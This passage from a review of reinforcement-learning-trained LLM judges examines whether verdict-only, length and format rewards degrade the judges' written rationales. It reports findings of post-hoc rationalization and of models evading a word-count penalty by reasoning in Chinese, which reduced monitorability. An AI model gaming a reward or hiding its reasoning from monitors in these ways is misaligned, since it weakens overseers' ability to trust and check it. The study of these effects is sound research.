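Lai and colleagues made a similar comparison with judges trained from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used PPO instead of GRPO, and their training data combined general preferences with coding and mathematics. The reward again depended only on the verdict. They tested each judge on the benchmarks HelpSteer3, RewardBench2 (which includes factual accuracy, mathematics and safety) and PPE Preference (human votes between chatbots' answers).

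The table gives percentages before and after training. The last column is the share of all pairs on which the judge gave the right verdict and reasons that matched the reference.

| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right verdict, matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B | RewardBench2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
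| 8B | PPE Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B | RewardBench2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| 14B | PPE Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

The 14B judge's reasons got clearly worse. Spurious correctness rose by seven to nine percentage points on every benchmark, while accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points.

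Spurious correctness can rise without any rationale getting worse. The rate is measured only over correct verdicts, so it goes up when a judge gets more pairs right for poor reasons, even if its reasons on other pairs stay the same. This can't fully explain the 14B judge's increase. Its share of RewardBench2 pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons (last column) fell by 7.7 points, so it stopped giving good rationales on some pairs where it used to give them.

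The 8B judge barely changed on HelpSteer3 and PPE Preference. On RewardBench2, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and cases where its reasons also matched made up more than half of that gain. This fits the argument that a verdict-only reward can improve reasoning where better reasoning leads to more correct verdicts. The 14B judge gained little accuracy on the same benchmark, possibly because it had little left to gain.

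Before training, the 14B model had lower spurious correctness than the 8B model on all three benchmarks. After training, the two were within about three points of each other. The larger model seems to have lost its advantage in giving reasons but kept a small advantage in accuracy on two of the benchmarks. Two models are too few to show that larger judges generally lose more from this training. Both teams report a single figure for each trained judge on each test, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

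### Does one-sided praise mean that the judge chose first?

Wang and colleagues infer from the rise in one-sided praise that the judge often picks the winner first. If they are right, verdict-only training produces post-hoc rationalization as well as vaguer reasons. But DeepSeek-R1 labelled only the finished text, and the set-up could produce such praise no matter when the judge decided.

The judge's instructions were to list reasons in order of importance, and people who write such lists often put one strength in each item. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled each reason separately. If a list praises A's warning in one item and criticises B's advice in the next, the first item is one-sided praise, even though the list as a whole compares the answers.

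One-sided praise may not be a reliable sign that a judge decided early. Wang and colleagues rewarded one judge for matching the experts' reasons as well as for its verdicts, and one-sided praise made up only 0.05% of its reasons. If the sign were reliable, that judge would almost never have decided early, which is hard to believe of a model that started with 17.8% one-sided praise. A simpler explanation is that the experts' points describe faults, so the reward taught the judge to write about faults. A reward can evidently change how much one-sided praise a judge writes by changing its style, and verdict-only training may have done the same in the opposite direction.

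### How far to trust the graders

Wang and colleagues' two main findings, lower rationale consistency and more one-sided praise, are related. GPT-5 kept only points about faults, so a judge that writes "B never mentions the danger" is more likely to match the experts than one that writes "A warns of the danger", although both describe the same difference. A change from criticism to praise would therefore lower rationale consistency even if the judge identified just as many differences as before. The shift towards vague reasons suggests that the rationales did lose some substance, but the fall in consistency probably overstates how much.

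Wang and colleagues told the judge to give specific reasons and to avoid being vague or repetitive, which makes the shift towards vagueness more striking. However, the scores only describe a list that the judge was required to write. If a judge also reasons privately before writing the list, the list could get worse while the private reasoning stays the same.

Rationale consistency seems to depend little on which model does the grading. When Wang and colleagues replaced one grading model with another, the surveyed models' scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983), and the models ranked similarly on the creative-writing pairs. This is good evidence that different language models match the lists in the same way. It doesn't show that they are right to give no credit for praise, since both graders followed the same instructions and used the same human points.

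The weak point in Lai and colleagues' work is the reference rationales, all of which Gemini 3 Pro wrote. For HelpSteer3, the model merged the comments of three human reviewers and had to treat their findings as true. RewardBench2 and PPE Preference have no such comments, so Lai and colleagues gave the model the correct label and asked it to explain why that answer had won. If it found no important difference between the answers, it had to justify the label with minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting.

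Some of these references may therefore be post-hoc rationalizations themselves. For example, human voters might prefer an answer because it is funny, while Gemini 3 Pro, knowing only which answer won, attributes the win to its structure. A judge that mentioned the humour would then count as spuriously correct. The HelpSteer3 results are more trustworthy for this reason, and they show the same pattern, with a clear decline for the 14B judge and almost no change for the 8B judge.

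Gemini 3 Pro was both the grader and one of the models surveyed. On PPE Preference, it chose the better answer 62.7% of the time, less often than Qwen3-14B, but only 1.6% of its correct verdicts were counted as spurious. This low figure is little evidence of how good its reasons are, because they were compared with reasons it had also written. This is less of a problem for the trained judges, because the grader and references were the same before and after training.

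Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison can have more than one valid reason, but argue that the reasons must be fairly objective because strong models mostly agree with the references. GPT-5's result supports this argument, since GPT-5 comes from a different company than Gemini and still had a rate of only 3.4% on RewardBench2 when it reasoned first. Strong models might also agree because they share habits of explanation that people lack, but this is less of a concern on HelpSteer3, where people provided the reasons.

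They also had human annotators repeat the grader's task on 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B. The grader, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed well with the annotators, with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Like the grader, the annotators compared each rationale with the reference, so this checks how well the grader matched the two, not whether the references were correct. It also covers only the untrained model, and a grader could be less reliable on the style of writing that training produces.

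### Reports of richer reasoning

The developers of two judges describe their models' reasoning after reinforcement learning much more favourably. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer, compare the responses and recheck their correctness. Chen and colleagues describe JudgeLRM as verifying facts, catching errors and justifying its decisions, and say these behaviours emerged through training.

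Whitehouse and colleagues illustrate J1's habits with selected excerpts but don't report how often each habit occurred before and after training. They also explicitly prompt J1 for most of these habits, namely criteria, a detailed comparison and, where useful, a reference answer. When they call the reasoning "richer", they are comparing this prompt with another that made the judge write a plan first, not a trained judge with an untrained one.

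Chen and colleagues annotate in detail one JudgeLRM rationale that compares two sets of study notes on American history. One set repeats that the country has had a "tumultuous and tumultuous" history, and the other lists dated events. The rationale identifies the repetition and an error in the first set, which gives the founding year as 1775 instead of the accepted 1776. These reasons are specific and correct, and they show that a judge trained mainly on the accuracy of its scores can still write a good rationale.

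For contrast, Chen and colleagues show the output of a judge that learned by imitating example judgments. It gave both sets of notes 5 out of 10 and added a few general sentences. JudgeLRM started from a different model, which may already have written reasons as good as JudgeLRM's, so the contrast can't show that reinforcement learning improved them.

A sample from a smaller JudgeLRM model after 500 training steps is more mixed. A user wants to win back an ex-boyfriend, and one answer politely declines to give relationship advice. Following the four criteria in its prompt, the judge describes this answer as helpful, relevant, not misleading and detailed enough. Those remarks would fit many other polite refusals. Its criticism of the other answer is much more specific and quotes advertising lines that have nothing to do with the question.

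Chen and colleagues also report that JudgeLRM often assesses the first answer, then the second, and then compares them. This fixed order is a kind of template, but it is harmless if the judge fills it with details from the answers, so structure alone is poor evidence that a rationale is formulaic.

These examples are consistent with the before-and-after results. A judge can write some excellent rationales while its average gets worse, and J1 and JudgeLRM had different starting models, data and instructions from the judges that Wang et al. and Lai et al. tested. They may also be exceptions, since none of these studies scored J1 or JudgeLRM with the same measure before and after training.

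### Counting repeated words

The most direct test for formulaic rationales is to compare a judge's rationales with one another. Wang and colleagues did something similar by classing some reasons as generic, but their grader looked at reasons one at a time, so it would not detect a judge that made the same seemingly specific complaint about every pair.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares the vocabulary of two judges trained in the same way, except that one also received a reward for making the same main arguments as human reviewers. In critiques of the HelpSteer3 validation pairs, the judge trained on verdicts alone used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while the other used 4,436.

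The verdict-only judge also used the words "provides", "comprehensive", "clear", "engaging" and "specific" more often, while the other judge more often wrote "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated". The researchers conclude that judges trained only on outcomes tend to write superficial, templated feedback.

The large gap in vocabulary has more than one possible cause. The comparison doesn't adjust for length, and longer critiques contain more different words. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because new words become rarer as a text grows, so the second judge would have had to write several times as much. The instructions also asked both judges for only a brief summary of their reasoning, which may have encouraged stock phrases from the start.

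A bigger problem is that the comparison has no count from before training. If the original model used about 4,000 different adjectives and verbs, verdict-only training made its critiques much more repetitive. If it used about 1,600, verdict-only training changed little, and the reward for human arguments widened the vocabulary. The result shows that a verdict-only judge can write far more repetitively than a judge rewarded for its reasons, but not that it became more repetitive during training.

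Whitehouse and colleagues noticed a different kind of repetition in an early J1 experiment. When they added a bonus for less predictable output, which should encourage a model to explore, the judge's outputs became longer and more repetitive. Without the bonus, the reasoning of most J1 judges that compare two answers settled at around 500 tokens. It isn't possible to tell from that length whether the judges reuse the same phrases from one pair to the next.

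## Length penalties, length bonuses and token caps

Judges trained without any reward for length have not drifted towards short rationales. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 judges comparing two answers settled near 500 tokens, while a version that scores one answer at a time wrote 300 to 400. They attribute the difference to the comparison, which the single-answer version doesn't write. JudgeLRM's outputs grew longer during training, and its 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than its 3-billion-parameter one.

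If rationales shrink, the more likely causes are the length penalties and output limits that developers add to save computing time. But published experiments on judges have hardly tested ordinary length penalties, which lower the reward for every extra token. They have tested a bonus for longer reasoning, hard limits on output, and prompts that ask for a one-word verdict. Most of the evidence on penalties comes from models trained for other tasks, such as solving mathematics problems.

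### A bonus for longer reasoning

Chen and colleagues tested whether longer outputs made JudgeLRM a better judge by training the variant that earned an extra 0.2 for reasoning above 120 tokens and lost 1.0 at the token cap. They evaluated it on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 answer pairs that people labelled as a win for either answer or a tie. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.05 to 71.34. They conclude that encouraging verbosity does not help a judge.

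The damage was probably narrower than the F1 score suggests, and the judge trained with the bonus may just have missed more ties. Agreement with the human labels, which is the share of correct verdicts, stayed at 78.28%. Precision rose slightly, from 74.90 to 75.81, and only recall dropped, from 75.74 to 69.19. These figures are consistent if recall is averaged over the three labels, so that ties count for a third of it although they make up only about a tenth of the pairs. Recall on ties would then have fallen by about 25 percentage points, while recall on wins and losses would have risen by about 3.

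The bonus may also have had little effect for much of the training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the 0.2 bonus cancels out whenever every output in a group exceeds 120 tokens, a low threshold compared with J1's 500. Some of the change could therefore be variation between training runs. The scores also measure only verdicts, so they don't show whether the bonus made the rationales more specific or merely longer.

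### Limits that cut off the verdict

In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) had to deal with overlong outputs from a judge that picks the best of two to four answers to a question about an image. The judge first learned to write long reasoning by imitation, then trained with GRPO on a reward of 0.9 for the correct choice plus 0.1 for the correct format. The accuracy reward kept improving, but the format reward stalled or fell after several steps. Most outputs that failed the format check either repeated themselves or contained reasoning that was far too long or never ended.

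Pi and colleagues then gave zero reward to any output above a maximum length, whatever its verdict:

> reward = 0 if the output exceeds 1,024 tokens, otherwise 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

They found that 1,024 worked best as the maximum. With this rule, both the accuracy reward and the format reward climbed steadily.

Unlike a penalty on every token, the rule ignores length below the limit, so an output of 1,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 100 tokens. Above the limit, the rule is severe. Suppose a judge writes five outputs, all correctly formatted. Three are correct and short enough, one is correct but too long, and one is wrong but short enough. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.1 respectively, which gives advantages of +0.81, −1.33 and −1.11, so training discourages the overlong correct output more than the wrong one.

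Reasoning was still useful under the limit. On VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of answers about images, the 7-billion-parameter judge that learned long reasoning before reinforcement learning chose correctly 75.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a version that skipped that first stage. Pi and colleagues nevertheless list the reasoning's length as a limitation, because it makes each judgment slower and more expensive.

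A token cap can also lower a judge's score without any change to the judge. Gnani.AI trained a 26-billion-parameter judge during its work on the language model Evon v3.3. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge's JudgeBench score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 under a limit of 4,096 tokens. Some outputs never reached the tag that contains the verdict. If those outputs would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, cutting off about 5% of outputs would explain the whole drop.

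The judge was trained with a heavy penalty for missing verdicts. A correct ranking earned 4 points, an unreadable verdict lost 8 points, and a readable verdict could score no lower than −6 before a small final adjustment. Even a judge trained this way can fail to give a readable verdict if its token limit is too low.

A higher token limit would let the Evon judge finish its truncated outputs, because it had not learned to write less. Raising the limit has no effect on a judge that has learned to write short rationales from a length penalty, because its outputs already end well below the existing limit.

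Truncation removes the end of an output, which contains the verdict when the reasons come first. It affects only the longest outputs, which probably concern the hardest pairs. A length penalty, by contrast, can remove padding or evidence from anywhere in the output. Developers can detect truncation by counting how many outputs reach a verdict, and Raj and colleagues advise them to check this at the token limit they use in training.

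A length limit during training can also train a judge to be brief. MR. Judge gave no reward to outputs that exceeded the limit, so training favoured outputs that finished within it.

### How much accuracy written reasoning adds

A length penalty harms verdicts more when they depend more on the text it removes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared short and long judgments by 13 general-purpose models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none of them specially trained as judges. Each model saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct.

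Each model was prompted for a single word with a 10-token limit in one setting, and for step-by-step reasoning with an 8,192-token limit in the other. Each model made 64,824 judgments per setting, on questions about mathematics, science and general reasoning. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy with one word | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
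| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Across 13 models, written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of about three percentage points, but most of this came from the weaker models. The median gain was only a quarter of a point. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, the two most accurate models when giving one-word verdicts, did worse with written reasoning.

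The benefit also depended on the task. One-word verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 models on mathematics, but written reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general reasoning. The difference was greatest on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 71.4% with one-word verdicts and 94.6% with written reasoning.

The mathematics result probably understates how much reasoning helps an ordinary judge. The models had the reference answer, so they could often just check whether two numbers matched, and the one-word prompt told them to look only at the final answer. A judge that compares two answers without a reference has to work out which one is right. Laddha and colleagues leave this harder task for future work.

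They also asked the models to score open-ended text from 1 to 5, with mixed results. On the quality of conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the scores of two large models, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. On summaries, Phi-4 correlated slightly better with human ratings, at 0.52 against 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning.

Laddha and colleagues left three models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, out of their comparison of one-word and reasoned verdicts. These models always reason first, so they reached the 10-token limit before giving a verdict. Their failure to answer would have been caused by truncation, whereas the other 13 models gave short answers because the prompt asked for them.

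These results suggest that accuracy protects rationales from a length penalty more in some cases than in others. If one-word verdicts are just as accurate, a penalty can remove all the reasoning without making the verdicts worse. Even Qwen3-4B's gain on WinoGrande, a factor of 1.32, is below the 1.36 that careful rationales needed to offset the penalty in the earlier worked example, though it would be enough under a weaker penalty.

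### Length penalties on models that are not judges

Raj and colleagues used their judge to train a version of Evon to write better answers. For each prompt, Evon wrote 16 outputs, and the judge compared them in pairs. Evon reasoned before answering, but the judge saw only the answers, and the length of the reasoning began to drift. Raj and colleagues tried three ways of controlling it:

- A reward for the shortest reasoning cut its average length from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved.
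- A two-sided target, which discouraged reasoning that was either too long or too short, cut the length by 60%. Evon's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by more than 25 points.
- A one-sided penalty applied only to reasoning above a generous budget. Raj and colleagues adopted this design and report that it preserved the judge's score.

The judge's score did not show that the reasoning had disappeared, because the judge's input did not include it. The AIME result shows that shortening the reasoning can seriously harm performance on problems that require more of it. A judge trained on labelled verdicts is partly protected, because its reward falls if it drops reasoning required for correct verdicts.

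Peng and colleagues tested the plain per-token penalty they had analysed. One small model trained with this penalty solved 76.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an average of 421 tokens. When trained without the penalty, it solved 85.1% using an average of 1,921 tokens. The two runs also differed slightly in how they calculated advantages, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

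On AIME 2025, a much harder test, the same model's accuracy fell only from 25.0% to 23.3%, and its outputs became about 9% shorter. A second model lost 10.0 points on GSM8K and 3.3 on AIME. The penalty removed far more text and lowered accuracy more on the easy problems than on the hard ones, despite Peng and colleagues' warning about hard problems.

One possible reason is that when every output in a group is correct, GRPO can only reward differences in length. Training a judge may often produce similar groups. In 78% of the Evon judge's training groups, every output chose the same side. Raj and colleagues therefore stopped dividing its advantages by the standard deviation, because dividing would have magnified small differences in the scores, as it does with small differences in length.

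Peng and colleagues also propose a remedy in *Think Dense, Not Long*. They compare the length of each correct output only with the lengths of other correct outputs, and weaken the penalty on problems the model often gets wrong. With this method, the first model solved 85.0% of GSM8K in 1,211 tokens, almost matching its accuracy without a length penalty.

### Why a plain penalty can reward guessing

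*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how a plain length penalty can remove the evidence behind an answer while leaving the answer fluent. The model uses a shopper's clicks, purchases and other activity to predict their next search. It writes a short rationale and then a search query. The training reward combines several measures of the query's quality, including scores from another language model that isn't given the rationale's length.

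The developers trained the same starting model with several rewards. In the table, grounding measures whether the shopper's behaviour supports the query, and expression measures how well the query reads. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Query quality | Outputs with written reasoning | Median reasoning length | Grounding | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 73.2% | 97.0% | 62 tokens | 0.76 | 0.76 |
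| Plain length penalty | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0 tokens | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Fixed budget, good queries only | 74.0% | 97.4% | 42 tokens | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Final design | 78.6% | 98.5% | 14 tokens | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Under the plain penalty, quality initially rose to 72.8% with a median of only 6 tokens of reasoning. As training continued, the reasoning almost disappeared and quality fell below its pre-penalty level of 65.5%, so anyone who evaluated the model only halfway through training could have missed the problem.

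The final queries read better than those from quality-only training, but their grounding was only half as good. This flaw resembles a formulaic rationale, but it appeared in the query itself because almost no rationale remained.

The developers explain that a plain length penalty does not account for why an output is short. The shopper's intention may be obvious, or the model may have guessed a popular search without using the evidence. Long reasoning can likewise be repetitive or necessary.

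Suppose a vague query has a quality of 0.5 and no rationale, while a well-supported query has a quality of 0.8 and a 60-token rationale. A penalty of 0.006 per token reduces the second query's reward to 0.44, which is below the vague query's 0.5.

The final design applies a penalty only to queries that pass a quality check, and only to reasoning above a budget. It sets the budget separately for each input, based on the shorter rationales among the model's own good outputs. The main part of the reward is

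> reward = quality × exp(−strength × excess),

where the excess is the number of tokens above the budget, divided by the budget. If the budget is 40 tokens and the strength is 0.2, the well-supported query has an excess of 0.5 and keeps a reward of 0.72. Being shorter than the budget earns nothing extra, so the vague query stays at 0.5.

### When brevity removes only padding

The final design produced better queries than quality-only training and used less than a quarter as much reasoning, so much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary. The 78.6% may overstate the result, however, because the same evaluator scored both training and testing.

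In a separate experiment, a short rationale that covered only the behavioural evidence helped a model predict a shopper's query about as much as a full five-part rationale did. The developers gave the model the shopper's history with no rationale, the short one or the full one. They removed the correct query from the rationales so that the model could not copy it. The overlap between the predicted and actual queries, measured with ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.228 with no rationale, 0.315 with the short one and 0.310 with the full one.

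The evidence accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Removing it from the full rationale caused the largest consistent drop, while removing the list of possible queries or the explanation of how products were related made little difference. For the grape judge, the equivalent would be to keep "B recommends ten grapes a day, which could poison the dog" and drop sentences that restate the request.

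*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea during training on mathematics. It divides the reasoning into steps and measures how much each step raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer. Most steps raise it little or not at all, and only 4% raise it by more than 0.5.

Li and colleagues penalize a correct solution that is longer than the median correct solution in its group, spreading the penalty over its steps so that those contributing least receive the most. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 64.3% fewer tokens than before training, and its average accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens, and its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. Part of the accuracy gains probably comes from the reward for correct answers, so they don't show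 that shortening alone improves accuracy.

The method is designed to spare useful steps, but it could encourage verdict-first rationales, although nobody appears to have tested this. Suppose a judge opens with "Answer A is clearly better", and this raises its probability of the correct verdict from 50% to 99%, a gain of 0.68 in log-probability. The later sentences about kidney failure can add no more than 0.01, so they would take most of the penalty even though they contain all the evidence. If the evidence had come first, it would have produced most of the gain.

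### Whether shorter reasons are less faithful

No published study appears to train the same judge with and without a length penalty and test whether its reasons stay faithful. Experiments on judges show that shorter output can lead to worse verdicts, either because a token limit cuts off the verdict or because the task requires written reasoning. In experiments on other models, plain length penalties can shorten the reasoning and make the answers worse. None of these results shows that a length penalty makes a judge's reasons less faithful.

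The closest evidence comes from general reasoning models. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three methods of encouraging shorter reasoning on three models. It measures faithfulness by how well the written reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do (simulatability), and monitorability by how well an outside monitor can use the reasoning to detect a particular behaviour. As the title says, shortening the reasoning does not always harm either property, though it may sometimes do so.

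The researchers describe two earlier studies with mixed results. A 2025 study found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. Some models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because the penalty counted words by the spaces between them, and Chinese text has few spaces. A 2026 study using toy tasks found that penalizing reasoning above a fixed length did reduce monitorability. Each study tested a single penalty, and neither measured faithfulness.

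A test from the RecGPT-Mobile-V2 project shows why a short rationale can be hard to interpret. During training with the plain penalty, the model went through a stage when its reasoning was often a single token. Deleting that token lowered query quality by 11.1 percentage points, but replacing it with a shuffled token changed quality by only 0.2 points. The model needed some token between the prompt and the query, but it hardly mattered which one, so the drop after deletion doesn't show that the token summarised the model's reasons.

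## Format rewards and the order of reasons and verdict

Format rewards check only the structure of the output. They are an obvious possible cause of poor rationales, because a judge that has to fill a reasoning section may fill it with anything. Most of these formats also put the reasons before the verdict, which is meant to make the verdict depend on them.

### What the check covers

Chen and colleagues give JudgeLRM a reward of 1.0 for correct tags and 2.0 for ranking the two answers correctly. The model can also earn up to 1.0 for matching or nearly matching the labelled scores, and 0.2 if the gap between its two scores is at least as wide as the gap between the labelled ones.

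The published rule doesn't require any text between the reasoning tags. Suppose the label gives 9 to the answer that warns about grapes and 2 to the one that recommends them. A judge that leaves the reasoning tags empty and gives scores of 9 and 2 receives the full 1.0 for format and the maximum total of 4.2. If it instead explains the kidney risk, notes the unwanted list and gives 8 and 3, it also receives 1.0 for format, but only 3.6 in total because its scores are slightly off.

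Think-J, a judge built mainly at Alibaba, has the same gap. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) subtract 0.5 for a wrong format, but the search pattern they give for checking it accepts any text between the reasoning tags, or no text at all.

A format reward also stops affecting training once the judge has learned the format. It cancels out when every output in a group earns it, as JudgeLRM's length bonus does, and then favours neither careful text nor filler.

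However, while some outputs still break the format, the format check can affect training more than the verdict does. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called Branch-and-Rethink with a reward of −100 for malformed output, −10 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. Suppose a group of eight outputs has four correct verdicts, three wrong ones and one malformed output. The mean reward is −16.25, and the advantages are +0.51 for the correct verdicts, +0.20 for the wrong ones and −2.62 for the malformed output. Training then reinforces even the wrong verdicts, because they are correctly formatted and so score above the mean. Jiao and colleagues chose the large penalty so that the judge would learn the format first.

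### Training with and without the check

Four teams report how a format reward affected accuracy. *RM-R1* reports no significant difference and suggests that earlier training had already taught its models to format their answers. The other three teams give figures. One of the tests, FollowBenchEval, uses 205 pairs to check whether a judge detects broken instructions, such as an exceeded word limit.

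| Judge | Test | Accuracy without format reward | Accuracy with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | PPE Correctness | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| J1, 8B | JudgeBench | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| J1, 8B | FollowBenchEval | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 8B | Average of three benchmarks | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | Average of three benchmarks | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Think-J, 7B | RewardBench | 81.6% | 85.3% |
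| Think-J, 32B | RewardBench | 79.4% | 90.5% |

The differences hardly support Whitehouse and colleagues' conclusion that the format reward made J1 marginally worse. With the format reward, J1 got six fewer pairs right on JudgeBench and two more on FollowBenchEval. Adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts should have made no difference, but the FollowBenchEval score fell from 48.3% to 42.0% in that run. Two runs of effectively the same recipe can evidently differ by much more than the format reward's apparent effect. It is also unclear whether the run with the format reward kept the negative reward.

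Removing the format reward had a much larger effect in Think-J. The 32B judge's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 92.0% to 67.3%. Its overall score was 79.4%, below the 86.5% that the same model scored before any training as a judge. The judge may have stopped reasoning or written verdicts that the program couldn't read, but Huang and colleagues don't describe its outputs. RM-R1's explanation doesn't account for the drop, because Think-J's models had also learned the format from examples beforehand.

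The 32B recipe was also fragile in other ways. It included a reward based on how strongly the judge preferred the winner, and raising that reward's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 cut accuracy to 74.8% even with the format reward in place. The best 7B recipe did not use this preference reward, so the 3.7 points it lost without the format reward are probably a better guide to what the format reward contributed.

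Only Jiao and colleagues report how removing the format check changed the text. Their judge skipped the reasoning steps and wrote only enough to give a verdict. Yet average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point at either size, which suggests that accuracy depended little on the reasoning that the check preserved.

### Prescribing the content of the reasoning

Tags don't determine what a judge writes between them, so some developers also prescribe the reasoning steps. Under RM-R1's prompt, the judge must first classify each question. If the question requires mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, the judge solves it and checks both answers against its own solution. For ordinary chat, it writes a rubric for that question with weighted criteria, justifies its choices, and then compares the answers, quoting or paraphrasing each.

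For the grape question, the rubric might give safety 60% of the weight and brevity 40%. Those weights would suit almost any question about feeding pets, so the quotations have to connect the rationale to this particular pair. But RM-R1's reward depended only on the verdict, so training included no check on whether the rubric was sensible or the quotations accurate. The RM-R1 judges in Lai and colleagues' survey had high rates of spurious correctness, which shows that the structure doesn't guarantee good reasons.

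DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each question and set of answers, then a critique, then the scores. Liu and colleagues again rewarded only the scores. Without the principles, the judge's overall benchmark result fell from 69.9 to 67.5, so the principles seem to help.

An experiment with untrained models suggests that which principles a model uses matters more than whether it uses any. On Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with its own. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, it reached 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B gained more, going from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the selected ones. The results with selected principles overstate the method's benefit, though, because the selection used the labels, so the principles that were kept can contain hints about which answer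 won.

Branch-and-Rethink comes closest to a fixed checklist. In the first pass, the judge chooses one to three criteria from a list of eight, such as information accuracy and safety awareness, and notes specific problems in each answer or writes "None identified". In the second pass, it reconsiders the answers using these notes and gives a verdict. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors, the judge chose "Implementation Capability" for 94% of coding questions and "Safety Awareness" for 91% of safety questions. The judge's choice of criteria evidently depends more on the type of question than on the pair of answers.

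Jiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o label each sentence in two judges' rationales by criterion. On coding questions, over 75% of Branch-and-Rethink's text was about implementation and computational precision, while only about 25% of the text from RRM-32B, a version of the Reward Reasoning Model, was about implementation. This measures whether a judge stays on topic, but a sentence like "the code works correctly" counts towards implementation as much as one that identifies a bug.

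The printed example contains both formulaic and specific reasons. A user asks for a C++ function, and both answers are correct. In the first pass, the judge writes that the logic is sound and the requirements are met, which would fit many pairs of working programs. In the second pass, it writes that one answer includes a working main program with examples, while the other has it commented out. This reason is specific to the pair, although the user asked only for the function.

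Using two passes improved accuracy. The 14B judge lost 2.5 points without the second pass, 1.7 when a generic instruction to re-evaluate replaced the chosen criteria, and 0.9 when a single prompt asked for everything. Adding a third or fourth pass lowered accuracy. Both passes received the verdict reward and the format penalty. Jiao and colleagues also tried rewarding the first pass for how much it improved the result, but average accuracy fell to 79.9%, which they attribute to a noisy signal.

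Whitehouse and colleagues changed the steps the judge had to follow while keeping J1's starting model, data and reward the same. With the plain prompt, the judge had to think and then give a verdict. With the planning prompt, it had to write an evaluation plan, carry it out and then give a verdict. The judge scored 59.2% on PPE Correctness and 42.0% on JudgeBench with the plain prompt, and 58.9% and 44.3% with the planning prompt. The reasoning they called richer came from the plain prompt, which includes instructions to do much of what they found. The planning prompt includes an instruction to stick to the plan, which may discourage rechecking.

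RM-R1, DeepSeek-GRM and Branch-and-Rethink all choose their criteria with both answers in context. A judge that already favours Answer A can pick criteria on which A does well, and its evaluation will still look principled.

### Reasons first or verdict first

The two direct comparisons of output order described earlier don't settle which order is better. *LLM as a Scorer*, from 2024 and now mainly of historical interest, shows only that order can shift scores. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, from 2026, favours giving the score first.

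JudgeLRM's results appear to support giving reasons before the verdict. Chen and colleagues trained two judges from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same dataset. One learned by imitating GPT-4's judgments, which begin with the scores, while the other, JudgeLRM, learned by reinforcement learning and reasons first. On PandaLM, the imitating judge agreed with the human labels on 73.6% of pairs and JudgeLRM on 78.3%.

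The gap was also widest in the category where the most pairs required reasoning. JudgeLRM's F1 score was 4.5 points higher in entertainment, where 29% of pairs required reasoning, and the two judges were level in office productivity, where 7% did. One would expect this if the written reasons improved the verdicts. However, the judges differ in training method as well as in output order, and the pattern is based on only five categories.

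The same problem affects the comparison of position bias. When Chen and colleagues swapped the answers, JudgeLRM kept its verdict on 84.5% of pairs, compared with 73.5% for the version of JudgeLM that gives its scores first. JudgeLM favoured the first answer on 19.8% of pairs and the second on 6.7%, while JudgeLRM favoured the first on 5.4% and the second on 10.1%. But JudgeLRM's starting model already kept its verdict on 77.1% of pairs. Training can also reduce position bias without changing the output order, as J1's consistency reward did.

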